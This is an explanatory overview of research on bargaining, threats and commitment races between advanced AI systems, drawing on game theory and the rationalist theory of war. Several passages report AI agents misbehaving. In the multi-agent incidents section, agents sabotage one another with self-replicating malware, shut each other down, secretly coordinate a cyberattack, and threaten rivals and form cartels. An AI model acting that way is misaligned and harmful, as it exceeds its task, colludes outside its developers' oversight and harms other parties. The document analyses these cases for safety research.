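# Bargaining and the avoidance of ruinous threats between advanced AI systems: a research agenda

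## What are bargaining, threats and escalation between AI systems?

AI systems bargain when they try to settle disputes over resources on behalf of different people or organisations, or in pursuit of their own goals. Researchers mostly study failures in which the systems make incompatible demands, back them with threats and carry the threats out, even though there was a deal that every side would have preferred. The researchers borrow their tools from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from the study of war and diplomacy. Most of the work is theory about systems more capable than any in use.

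Two AI systems, A and B, must divide a large block of computing capacity. A acts for one company and B for another; the person or body an AI system acts for is its *principal*. Each system can build a successor to finish the negotiation, and can fix in advance what that successor will do. Each builds one that will demand 60% and accept nothing less. They lock in these demands before either can check what the other has done, and the demands add up to 120%. The example so far comes from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Suppose each successor also has a fixed instruction to sabotage the other company's data centres if that company refuses its demand, even though this would badly harm its own side. Both successors refuse, because they can't do anything else, and both carry out the sabotage.

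Both companies would have been better off with an even split, or a 60–40 split in either direction, than with the sabotage. Economists call each of these splits a *Pareto improvement* on the sabotage because it leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. A *bargaining failure* is an outcome, such as a fight or an executed threat, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached.

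The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Without the punishments, it would have been mild here, since the capacity would stand idle and both companies would carry on as before. The punishments deliberately make it far worse, because a party with more to fear from disagreement will usually settle for less. A *threat* is a declared intention to harm another party unless it gives in to a demand, even though carrying out the threat would also harm the party making it. Once B has refused, the sabotage would only leave A worse off, so B may well suspect a bluff. A therefore needs a *credible commitment*, which binds its future behaviour in a way that others have good reason to believe. The successor with its fixed instructions is one, provided that B can inspect it in time.

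In *escalation*, each side raises the cost of disagreement step by step, hoping that the other will yield first. It can start even when neither side wants to fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni works, says possible causes of conflict include costly fighting to show resolve and retaliation for an attack that never happened. It cites as a near miss the false missile alert that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to treat as real. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues list among the possible results of bargaining failure great-power conflict and "AI flash wars", which are wars between automated systems that move too fast for people to stop.

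DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, such as algorithmic trading, a lawsuit, diplomacy between national AI projects, or talks about norms for settling space. Two AI systems might also bargain over the values of a successor that their developers train jointly. In DiGiovanni's model, each side reports a demand and a policy for what it will do if talks fail, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. The parties' own choices therefore partly determine the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail.

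### Two games

Much of the argument about such cases uses two small games. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), the research agenda that set out the subject, includes both with the payoffs below. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only how the numbers compare matters.

The Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
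| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Chicken:

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so they end at −2 each when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. Political scientists have used the game to model arms races, in which both sides arm although both would prefer that neither did.

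Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has an equilibrium in which A holds firm and B yields, and another with the roles reversed. Clifton uses the game to model threats. A player who holds firm commits to carrying out a threat unless the other side meets their demand, while a player who yields makes no such commitment. The two successors that each demand 60% are in the bottom right-hand cell.

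Clifton measures the incentive to defect by two quantities. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and fear is what it saves by defecting against someone who defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are 1. In Chicken greed is also 1, but fear is −9, because holding firm against an opponent who also holds firm is disastrous. A player in Chicken therefore wants to hold firm only if it expects the other to give way, and it gains a lot by convincing the other that it will hold firm. The classic way to do this is to throw one's steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If both drivers think of this, each has reason to do it first, and a *commitment race* begins.

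The ability to make binding commitments can thus help players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and harm them in Chicken. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that talk and mutual understanding don't help players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but if one can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other will prefer to cooperate too. In Chicken, a player who commits unconditionally not to yield wins if the other makes no such commitment, but if both commit, both get their worst outcome.

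Chicken has one more equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random. If B holds firm with probability q, A expects −q from yielding and (1 − q) − 10q from holding firm. These are equal when q is 0.1, so each player holds firm one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each loses 0.1 on average. If each player loses 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, q falls to 0.001, they crash once in a million games, and the average loss falls to 0.001. By this calculation, a worse punishment makes bargaining safer, which is a familiar argument for nuclear deterrence.

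This calculation holds only if both players have settled on that equilibrium and each knows the probability that the other will hold firm. Nothing in the game ensures these conditions. If A plays for the equilibrium that A prefers and B plays for the one that B prefers, they crash every time, however bad the crash is. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players will play *equilibrium selection*. DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume that the parties reach an equilibrium. One system may lock in a demand for 50% while the other locks in a demand for 70%.

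Chicken also leaves a lot out. Clifton observes that states in a crisis have private information about their strength and potential losses, negotiate over long periods and monitor each other to some extent. The top left-hand cell also treats mutual restraint as a single outcome, but two parties dividing a resource have many possible deals and disagree about which is right.

### What may set AI systems apart

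None of this is unique to AI systems, but Clifton argues that the AI case deserves separate study because advanced AI may change how well the parties can commit themselves, whether they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model one another.

Governments and firms struggle to make binding commitments. A government that threatens war can change its mind, and its opponents know that. The law even prevents some kinds of commitment. Clifton notes that a threatener typically cannot ask in public to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. An AI system might make its commitments more credible by letting others inspect its workings, or by delegating the negotiation to a subagent that must follow instructions the other side can audit.

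An AI system might go further and rewrite its own goals, or build a successor with different ones. A system that would have backed down could then be replaced by one that never will, whereas a human negotiator who dreads a fight cannot simply decide to stop dreading it. The system could also protect itself by giving its successor goals that make threats against it less harmful.

An AI system that can read another's code may be able to predict how the other will respond to an offer. That would prevent some of the misjudgements that lead people into wars. It would also let a system find out exactly which threats its opponent would give in to.

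Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties. These were expectations in 2020 rather than findings, and Clifton did not think they all supported the same conclusion. AI systems lack evolved signals, such as visible anger, that can make a human threat believable, and an opaque system may find it hard to convince anyone of anything. DiGiovanni's later model needs only cruder, partial commitments, such as delegating to a successor with a known approach to decisions, or writing bargaining norms into a public document that governs an AI model's conduct. The systems do not have to be able to verify each other's source code or edit themselves finely. For simplicity, however, DiGiovanni's model makes the large assumption that any commitments the systems make are fully credible.

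### Where the subject comes from

The usual starting point is Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which explains how a party can gain in a dispute by giving up some of its own freedom to act. Clifton's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, applied this idea to "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That December, Dafoe and colleagues, most at the AI company DeepMind, proposed making cooperation its own field of AI research. GovAI, the governance institute where Dafoe worked, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that their paper led to a $15 million foundation for such work. In April 2026 the Center published DiGiovanni's agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original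 strategies. The Center lists this as one of its two current agendas in its *Research Overview* and says the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities.

The 2020 agenda mostly lists open questions about "cooperation failures", a term Clifton uses for destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The questions cover the balance of power among AI developers and states, credibility, peaceful ways of bargaining, experiments with existing machine-learning methods, the behaviour of people who oversee AI systems, and the foundations of decision theory. Clifton also applies them to humans with powerful but narrow AI tools, who can fail to cooperate just as catastrophically as independent, agent-like machines.

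The Center on Long-Term Risk studies bargaining because it works to reduce *s-risks*, risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, and threats between AI systems could lead to such suffering. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no evident reason to make anyone suffer, but one that makes threats can have a reason. Threats target what the opponent most wants to avoid, so a system whose opponent cares about the welfare of others has a motive to threaten that welfare, and if it has bound itself to the threat, it may have to carry it out. The Center therefore ranks several kinds of deliberately inflicted suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation. That judgement depends on a long chain of events, and the Center acknowledges that some very capable people doubt an earlier step in it, that highly intelligent systems would fall into catastrophic conflict at all.

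People can care about this problem without sharing the Center's priorities. Conflict between powerful AI systems could kill a great many people, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of what it might have been. The Center makes both points to readers who give suffering no special weight, though it grants that the case is clearer for those who do. Dafoe and colleagues start from the gains that people and machines forgo when they fail to cooperate, for example when self-driving cars try to merge in heavy traffic or governments prepare for a pandemic. Threats are only part of what they want researchers to study. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* on multi-agent risks distinguishes conflict, in which AI systems fail to cooperate because their goals differ, from miscoordination between systems that share a goal and from collusion, in which systems cooperate where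 they should not.

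## Would solving alignment solve this, and why has it had less attention?

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It would not have helped the two companies that were dividing a block of computing capacity, because each system was already pursuing what its company wanted, which was the larger share. The conflict was between the companies, and an aligned system brings its principal's conflicts into the negotiation.

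Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, illustrates this argument with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both were aligned with human values. They still came close to one, and Torges thinks each would probably have preferred complete surrender to the war it was risking. On this view, alignment is enough only if the systems have identical goals and know that they do. The two governments did pull back, so the crisis is evidence that parties will risk a disaster they dread, but much weaker evidence about how often the disaster follows.

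Sometimes the principal wants its AI system to make threats. A company that expects to gain by frightening a competitor can tell its system to do so, and a system aligned with the company will obey. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such coercion. An AI system could threaten to publish private information it had gathered by surveillance, or hack a rival system to restrict its resources. If a developer intends its system to refuse such orders, a system aligned with the developer will refuse them from users. This does not help when the developer is itself one of the rivals, as a national AI project might be.

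In other cases, no principal wants the fight that its system gets into. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) calls this *unendorsed conflict*. For aligned systems to end up in it, a system must lack some skill that cooperation requires or misunderstand what its principal would want in such a dispute, and it must also fail to consult the principal in time. A system would meet both conditions if it retaliated within seconds against what looked like a cyberattack, based on a wrong guess about how much risk its owner would accept.

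The argument that alignment would help is that it makes the same two conditions less likely. A system that tries to learn what its principal wants will soon learn that the principal does not want a catastrophe, and it can advise restraint. Hammond and colleagues grant that sufficiently robust AI systems could handle a crisis better than people do, since they can quickly take in a lot of information, consider many possible outcomes and give well-calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty.

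Torges doubts that this would suffice. Even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have had incompatible ideas of an acceptable deal. Good advice can also be to hold firm, as in Chicken when an adviser expects the other side to yield. If the advisers on both sides expect the other side to yield, their principals will crash despite getting honest and loyal advice.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a small example of conflict between agents that were faithful to their instructions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic told several copies of its model Claude to convert one shared codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Each was pursuing the task it had been given. This was still unendorsed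 conflict, because nobody who asks for a code conversion wants malware. Better alignment would probably have prevented some of it, but wouldn't have removed the clash between the instructions.

### One system or several

All these cases need at least two systems that can seriously hurt each other, and a single dominant system would have no equal to fight. Clifton accepts that, at first sight, one dominant actor makes conflict less likely, but only once it is dominant. The struggle for dominance may be the most dangerous period, and a policy that favours concentrating power could set off an arms race. Clifton also notes that international relations scholars have studied for decades which distributions of power are safest, and that their work does not suggest a simple answer.

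The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled how one system might come to dominate. The first sufficiently powerful system prepares an attack that would permanently disable every potential rival, and the second prepares a defence. Let A be the time that the attack takes to prepare, D the time that the defence takes, and L the second system's lag behind the first. The attack comes first, and one system is left, if

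A < L + D.

The defender therefore has to make up for its late start as well as match the attacker's speed. If the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with little variation, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the chance of a single winner falls to about 3 in 1,000. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that an attack will take less time than the defence and less time than the lag. Either condition would be enough for one system to win, and in their model that system would bring peace only after successfully attacking everyone else.

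Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would nevertheless prefer several systems to one. If each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values and only one wins, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will take humanity's side, and people may keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But they acknowledge that humanity could die as a bystander in a persistent conflict between systems, and that if such conflict is likely enough, gambling once on a single system would be safer.

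A rough calculation shows how much depends on that exception. Let *a* be the chance that a single dominant system is aligned, *c* the chance that several systems fall into ruinous conflict, and *s* the chance that people do well among several systems that avoid it. Several systems are then the better bet if (1 − *c*) × *s* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 10% and *s* is 90%, several systems are better unless the chance of ruinous conflict is more than about 89%. If alignment research succeeds, so that *a* rises to 90% and *s* to 95%, a single system is better once that chance passes about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern. The better alignment goes, the more the choice between one system and several depends on whether the several systems can bargain.

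The calculation leaves out whom the single system obeys. A dominant system aligned with one company or government would have no rival to threaten, but everyone else would depend on that company's or government's goodwill. People who fear this have reason to want several systems, and therefore to care how those systems settle disputes.

Misaligned systems can bargain badly too. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that highly capable systems might not avoid bargaining failures. This applies as much to systems with their own goals as to those that serve a principal. Clifton and colleagues add that a conflict that is bad for people might not be bad for the systems. For example, two systems that didn't care about cities could fight over the land beneath them without regarding the cities' destruction as a loss.

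Bargaining between misaligned systems matters to us if people survive among them, if people are one of the parties, or if the systems carry out threats by causing suffering, which is the Center on Long-Term Risk's main worry. Someone who expects such systems to kill everyone may not care whether they waste resources afterwards. The Center also suggests that alignment may not be necessary for reducing the risk of conflict. A developer might fail to give a system the right goals but still make it slow to issue threats. How far developers can separate the two in practice is an open question, since a system that didn't turn out as intended in one respect might not in the other.

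### What developers could agree on

Developers could also arrive at a single system by agreement rather than by attack. Torges treats this as one of two ways they could prevent conflict between their systems. The other is to build separate systems that are compatible. Both would have to address a problem that Torges expects mainly when developers train their systems independently. A system learns to reach deals with the counterparts it meets in training, but a system from another laboratory may have learned different standards for what counts as an acceptable offer.

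Torges cites a human parallel, the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%. In fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies find that people cooperate less when playing with someone from another culture than with someone from their own, but Torges regards this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

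Developers could make their systems compatible by agreeing on parts of the training environment, the reward structure, or common instructions for the people who approve or reject a system's behaviour in practice negotiations. They could not simply install an agreed bargaining rule, because today's training methods leave such rules implicit in what the system has learned. A joint system would eliminate bargaining between AI systems if every developer took part.

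Both plans favour some developers over others, so the developers have a bargaining problem of their own. Torges compares them to two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. If one friend visibly commits to a concert, the other follows. If they must choose at the same moment, they may end up apart. If they will face the same choice many times, each may hold out now to get their way later. Developers in a close race have to choose at the same moment. Agreement seems close to guaranteed only when one developer is far ahead, but that developer may be able to dominate without an agreement.

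Torges is more hopeful about today's developers than about later, more capable AI systems, because the developers know less. A company can tell that a war between AI systems would be bad for it, but not which bargaining standard will suit it best in ten years, so it has little reason to hold out for a particular one. This advantage shrinks as companies learn what they stand to gain.

In Torges's view, a joint system would be safer, at least if the race is close. But it would be harder to set up, since rival teams would have to work under one management, and competing national projects might refuse. An agreement on compatible systems is largely self-enforcing, because a developer that breaks it also harms itself. Torges knew of no case in which parties had merged, or built one system in place of several, to solve a coordination problem; the parties had preferred common standards.

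### How much research there is

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the best-known count of company research. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the single category that fits best. Of these, 31 were on better use of human feedback and 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model. None were assigned to multi-agent safety, which covers risks from interactions between AI systems.

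That zero understates the work. Delaney and colleagues note that their search missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation and similar tendencies, partly because it looked for particular words in titles. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Other categories had gaps too. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy reported that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. The count still supports a rough ranking, with multi-agent safety near the bottom of what the companies published as safety research.

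The companies' own safety testing looked similar in August 2026, when Anderson found hardly any multi-agent tests in *system cards*, the documents in which developers report how they tested a new model. The exceptions were some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses.

Bargaining and threats are a small part of multi-agent safety, so even a perfect count of the field's papers would tell us little about how much attention these topics get. Hammond and colleagues, 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, describe a much broader field, listing seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three kinds of failure.

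| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception, miscoordination or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections alters how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training, or competition for users, favours agents with harmful dispositions or skills |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that keep adapting to one another enter dangerous feedback loops |
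| Commitment and trust | Parties that cannot bind themselves or trust each other miss gains, while binding commitments also make threats possible |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weaknesses |

Under these ten headings Hammond and colleagues name 33 more specific problems, from price-fixing to errors that spread through a network. Five of them directly concern bargaining, coercion or commitment. Coercion and extortion is listed under conflict, and bargaining is listed under information asymmetries. The other three are listed under commitment and trust: inefficient outcomes, threats and extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments. This count reflects how the field divides up its subject, and the share of researchers or money devoted to these problems could be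 quite different.

Funding is also hard to divide by topic. The $15 million that helped to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on cooperation in general, so counting all of it as spending on threats and commitments would exaggerate the effort several times over. There seems to be no good count of the papers, people or money devoted solely to work on threats and commitments between AI systems.

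Multi-agent risk has a small place in the international research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The main report has four parts, on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them and making society more resilient. "Multi-agent stability" is the sixth of ten principles in a companion report on AI agents. The summary for policymakers recommends adversarial testing of several agents working together, and monitoring groups of agents for coordinated misuse. Both recommendations concern agents that act together. No heading in the table of contents names bargaining, threats or commitments, although multi-agent stability could include them.

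### Why the work has lagged

Hammond and colleagues give two reasons why multi-agent risks in general have had too little attention. First, when they wrote, few advanced AI systems interacted with one another, and many of those that did worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Second, researchers were still far from knowing how to make even one system safe, and making several safe is harder. Both explanations come from people who work in the field, and they fit what the companies published.

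More incidents have occurred since then, but not of a kind that draws attention to bargaining. Anderson describes three prominent cases within a year, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had secretly coordinated. In all three, agents worked together towards a goal their developers had not approved. None involved AI systems threatening each other on behalf of rival principals. Anderson warns researchers against treating collusion as the only danger, because training agents to compete may lead to conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents.

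Developers may have given this problem less attention because no single company is responsible for it. Delaney and colleagues argue that when one AI system causes harm, people can trace the failure to the company that built it, and that company's reputation suffers. When harm comes from an encounter between two companies' systems, it may be unclear whom to blame, and regulators will find it hard to write rules for such cases. Rival developers might also have to test their systems against each other, which could expose trade secrets or raise concerns under competition law. Delaney and colleagues describe these incentives well, but they had no direct evidence of how the companies chose their projects, so the effect on research is still a reasonable guess.

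However, customers will want agents that deal smoothly with other agents, and Delaney and colleagues expected this commercial incentive to make multi-agent safety more relevant to the companies. It may do less to encourage work on threats, because a customer may want an agent that drives a hard bargain, or at least one that others can't exploit. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of a later model.

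The field also lacks an agreed benchmark, a standard test for comparing results. In 2021 Torges proposed benchmarks as a way to show machine-learning researchers how AI agents fail to cooperate when their developers have not coordinated. The system cards that Anderson examined suggest that none has become routine. The lack of a benchmark may keep researchers away, but this is conjecture, and the lack could as easily be a result of the field's neglect as a cause of it.

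Finally, much of the relevant mathematics is far from the daily work of training models. Researchers have designed methods for learning agents to reward one another for cooperating, or to influence how others learn. According to Hammond and colleagues, these methods had worked only with fairly simple agents in simple environments, and by early 2025 nobody had really applied them to agents built on language models. They add that many of the results on credible commitment and mutual transparency were still theoretical. This gap plausibly discourages people who train models from working on this problem, but that is a conjecture.

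## Why do rational parties fail to strike a deal that both prefer to conflict?

Part of that mathematics began as a puzzle in the study of war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so two states that end a war on certain terms would both have done better to agree to those terms at the start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that most accounts of why rational leaders go to war don't address this puzzle. They explain why a leader might expect to gain from fighting, but not why the leader couldn't gain more from a settlement. The absence of a world government, a popular explanation among political scientists, shows only that nothing stops states from fighting.

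Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, win or lose. A then expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting and B prefers any share above 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*A and *c*B, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the more the parties stand to lose by fighting, the more deals both prefer to it. Because Fearon measures the costs relative to the stakes, a war that does little damage also leaves a wide range if the prize is trivial.

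The result needs only modest assumptions: that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the prize can be divided finely. Explaining a war between rational parties then means explaining why they failed to agree on a deal in the range both prefer to fighting.

### Private information

Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 80%, while B believes A's chance is 50%. A expects 70 from fighting and won't settle for less. B expects 40, so it will concede at most 60. No split satisfies both, although if both knew the true odds, whatever they are, there would be a range of splits 20 wide that both preferred to fighting.

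Two governments might disagree like this because wars are complicated and their analysts reason differently. Fearon treats that as a limit on their rationality and sets it aside, since fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two rational parties' estimates differ, at least one party must know something the other doesn't, such as a battle plan or what an ally will do. Both can work this out, so each should distrust its own estimate, and both could gain by pooling what they know. Private information therefore explains a war only if the parties also have a reason to hide it or lie about it.

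Each side wants a good deal as well as peace, and this can lead to war when one side doesn't know what fighting would cost the other. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, both agree that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and A makes one demand that B must either accept or fight. A thinks there is a 40% chance that war would cost B 10, in which case B would concede up to 70, and a 60% chance that it would cost B 30, in which case B would concede up to 90. If A demands 70, B will certainly accept. If A demands 90, it has a 60% chance of getting 90 and a 40% chance of a war, which is worth 50 to A after its own costs. That averages 74, so A demands 90 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

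B could tell A that its cost is only 10. But if its real cost were 30, it would gain 20 by being believed, so it would say this in either case and A learns nothing. Fearon proves a general version of both points. Under broad conditions, the best demand carries some risk of war, and announcements that cost nothing to make don't reduce it. An action such as mobilising troops can be more informative, but only if a less determined state would be unwilling to take it, and the actions that best meet this condition could themselves start a war.

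Fearon's best historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. It had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians, confident in their strength, refused to make real concessions. Japan could not just tell the Russians that its army was better than they thought, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

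Clifton reports a 2011 result by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay on how costly war must be before rational parties can always avoid it, despite what they don't know. In their model, each side knows both sides' costs of fighting but not how strong the other is. Both agree on how likely each level of strength is and on how the odds of victory depend on strength, and either can reject a settlement and fight. A peaceful settlement then exists if and only if the costs of war are large enough. It has to give each side what the strongest possible version of that side would expect from war, because a weaker version can always pretend to be the strongest.

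Let *w*A be the chance of winning that the strongest possible A would expect to have, and *w*B the same for B. With a prize of 1, the condition is

*w*A + *w*B − 1 ≤ *c*A + *c*B.

If the strongest A would expect to win 80% of the time and the strongest B 50% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.3. For a prize of 100, the combined costs must then be at least 30 to guarantee peace, so costs of 10 each are too low and 15 each are just enough.

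Clifton doubts that real parties would meet the model's conditions. They may start with different beliefs, they may disagree about how strength translates into victory, and they will probably keep their costs secret. They could ask a third party to estimate these quantities from public data, but they would have to agree on one they both trust. If they tried to negotiate the estimates between themselves, that could become another bargaining problem.

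Even where the theory applies, it does not predict whether war will occur. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, A demands 90 either way, and a fact that A cannot see determines whether the demand leads to war.

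### Shifting power

Private information explains the start of some wars better than it explains their length. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years (Powell 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*). Powell also notes that the British government was very unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s. It went to war in 1939, after it had become more confident about them, because it concluded that he wanted more than it would ever concede.

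Bargaining can fail even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 60% today but will rise to 90% before they can divide the prize. A will then expect 80 from fighting, which leaves at most 20 for B. If B fights today, it expects 30. Both would do better than war if A promised B 40 and kept the promise, but B attacks now because it knows A will have no reason to keep the promise once A is strong.

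Political scientists call this a preventive war. The underlying cause is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit everyone but at least one party would later have reason to break it. Political scientists often blame the rise of the stronger power instead, but Fearon argues that the rise would be harmless if A could commit now to keeping the deal later.

Powell works out how large the shift must be. In his model the parties divide a stream of benefits, one portion in each period, and either can use force at any time to secure an expected amount for itself. To buy peace, the rising party A can hand over the whole of the present portion. It can also promise B future benefits, but B will believe this only up to the point where A would do better by fighting. If all of that comes to less than B can secure by force today, B fights. Write *M*A(*t*) and *M*B(*t*) for what each can secure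 by force at time *t*, *V* for the present value of the whole stream, and *δ* for the weight that the parties give to the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

*δM*A(*t* + 1) − *M*A(*t*) > *V* − [*M*A(*t*) + *M*B(*t*)].

The left-hand side is the shift in power over one period, and the right-hand side is the *bargaining surplus*, which is what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, A's expected gain from war rises from 50 to 80, a shift of 30, and the surplus is 100 − (50 + 30) = 20. If A's chance had risen only to 75%, the shift would have been 15 and B could have got as much as 35 by waiting, so it would have had no reason to attack.

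The speed of a rise in one party's power therefore matters as well as its size. When the parties have something to divide in every period, a slow rise may leave room for a deal each time, even if the same rise in one jump leads to war.

The same mechanism operates when the parties bargain over something that is itself a source of power. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967, are high ground that gives their holder a military advantage. A state that gives up such a position will be weaker in the next negotiation, and it cannot rely on its opponent not to exploit that weakness. Powell describes another danger that doesn't depend on a shift in power. If each side must pay for an army indefinitely to deter the other, a war that might remove the threat can look cheaper than peace.

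### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. If the whole prize of 100 must go to either A or B, no available outcome lies between 50 and 70.

Fearon accepted indivisibility as a logically possible cause of war but doubted that it was a common one, because states can pay compensation, bring in other issues or take turns. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Powell objects that indivisibility is not a separate cause. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. If A and B instead draw lots that give A a 60% chance of the prize, they expect 60 and 40, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting.

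Clifton adapts this into a *simulated conflict*. Two countries that both trust a war simulator could run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Each would have the same odds of winning as in a real war, without the losses from fighting. Researchers have since developed the idea as a commitment that AI systems might make to each other.

If A loses the draw, it has nothing but can still expect 50 from a real war, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. The version of Clifton's agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted online as a series adds that the parties must disclose the facts needed to construct the settlement, such as those that determine the odds. Each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength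 to the simulator, just as it would to its opponent. An indivisible prize therefore raises the same problems of commitment and private information.

### Two ideas of a fair share

Even if A and B have no secrets, can bind themselves to any deal and can divide the prize as they like, they still have to choose a point between 50 and 70. Fearon's simple model avoids this problem by letting one side make a final demand, so with full information that side takes the whole surplus. If neither side can make a final demand, each may appeal to a principle for dividing the surplus, and reasonable principles conflict.

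Let two players divide 10 units of something, with nothing for either if they disagree. Player 1 can use at most 6 units, while player 2 could use all 10. Economists have proposed several rules for such cases, known as *bargaining solutions*. Write *V*1 and *V*2 for what the players get from an agreement and *d*1 and *d*2 for what they get from disagreement. The *Nash solution* is the agreement that maximises

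(*V*1 − *d*1) × (*V*2 − *d*2).

Here that means maximising *V*1 × *V*2 when the two add up to 10, and the answer is 5 each. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* instead gives the players gains in proportion to the most that each could have hoped for. It is the agreement that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement and for which

(*V*1 − *d*1) / (*V*2 − *d*2) = (max *V*1 − *d*1) / (max *V*2 − *d*2).

Player 1 can get at most 6 and player 2 can get at most 10, so their shares must be in the ratio 6 to 10. Player 1 gets 3.75 and player 2 gets 6.25.

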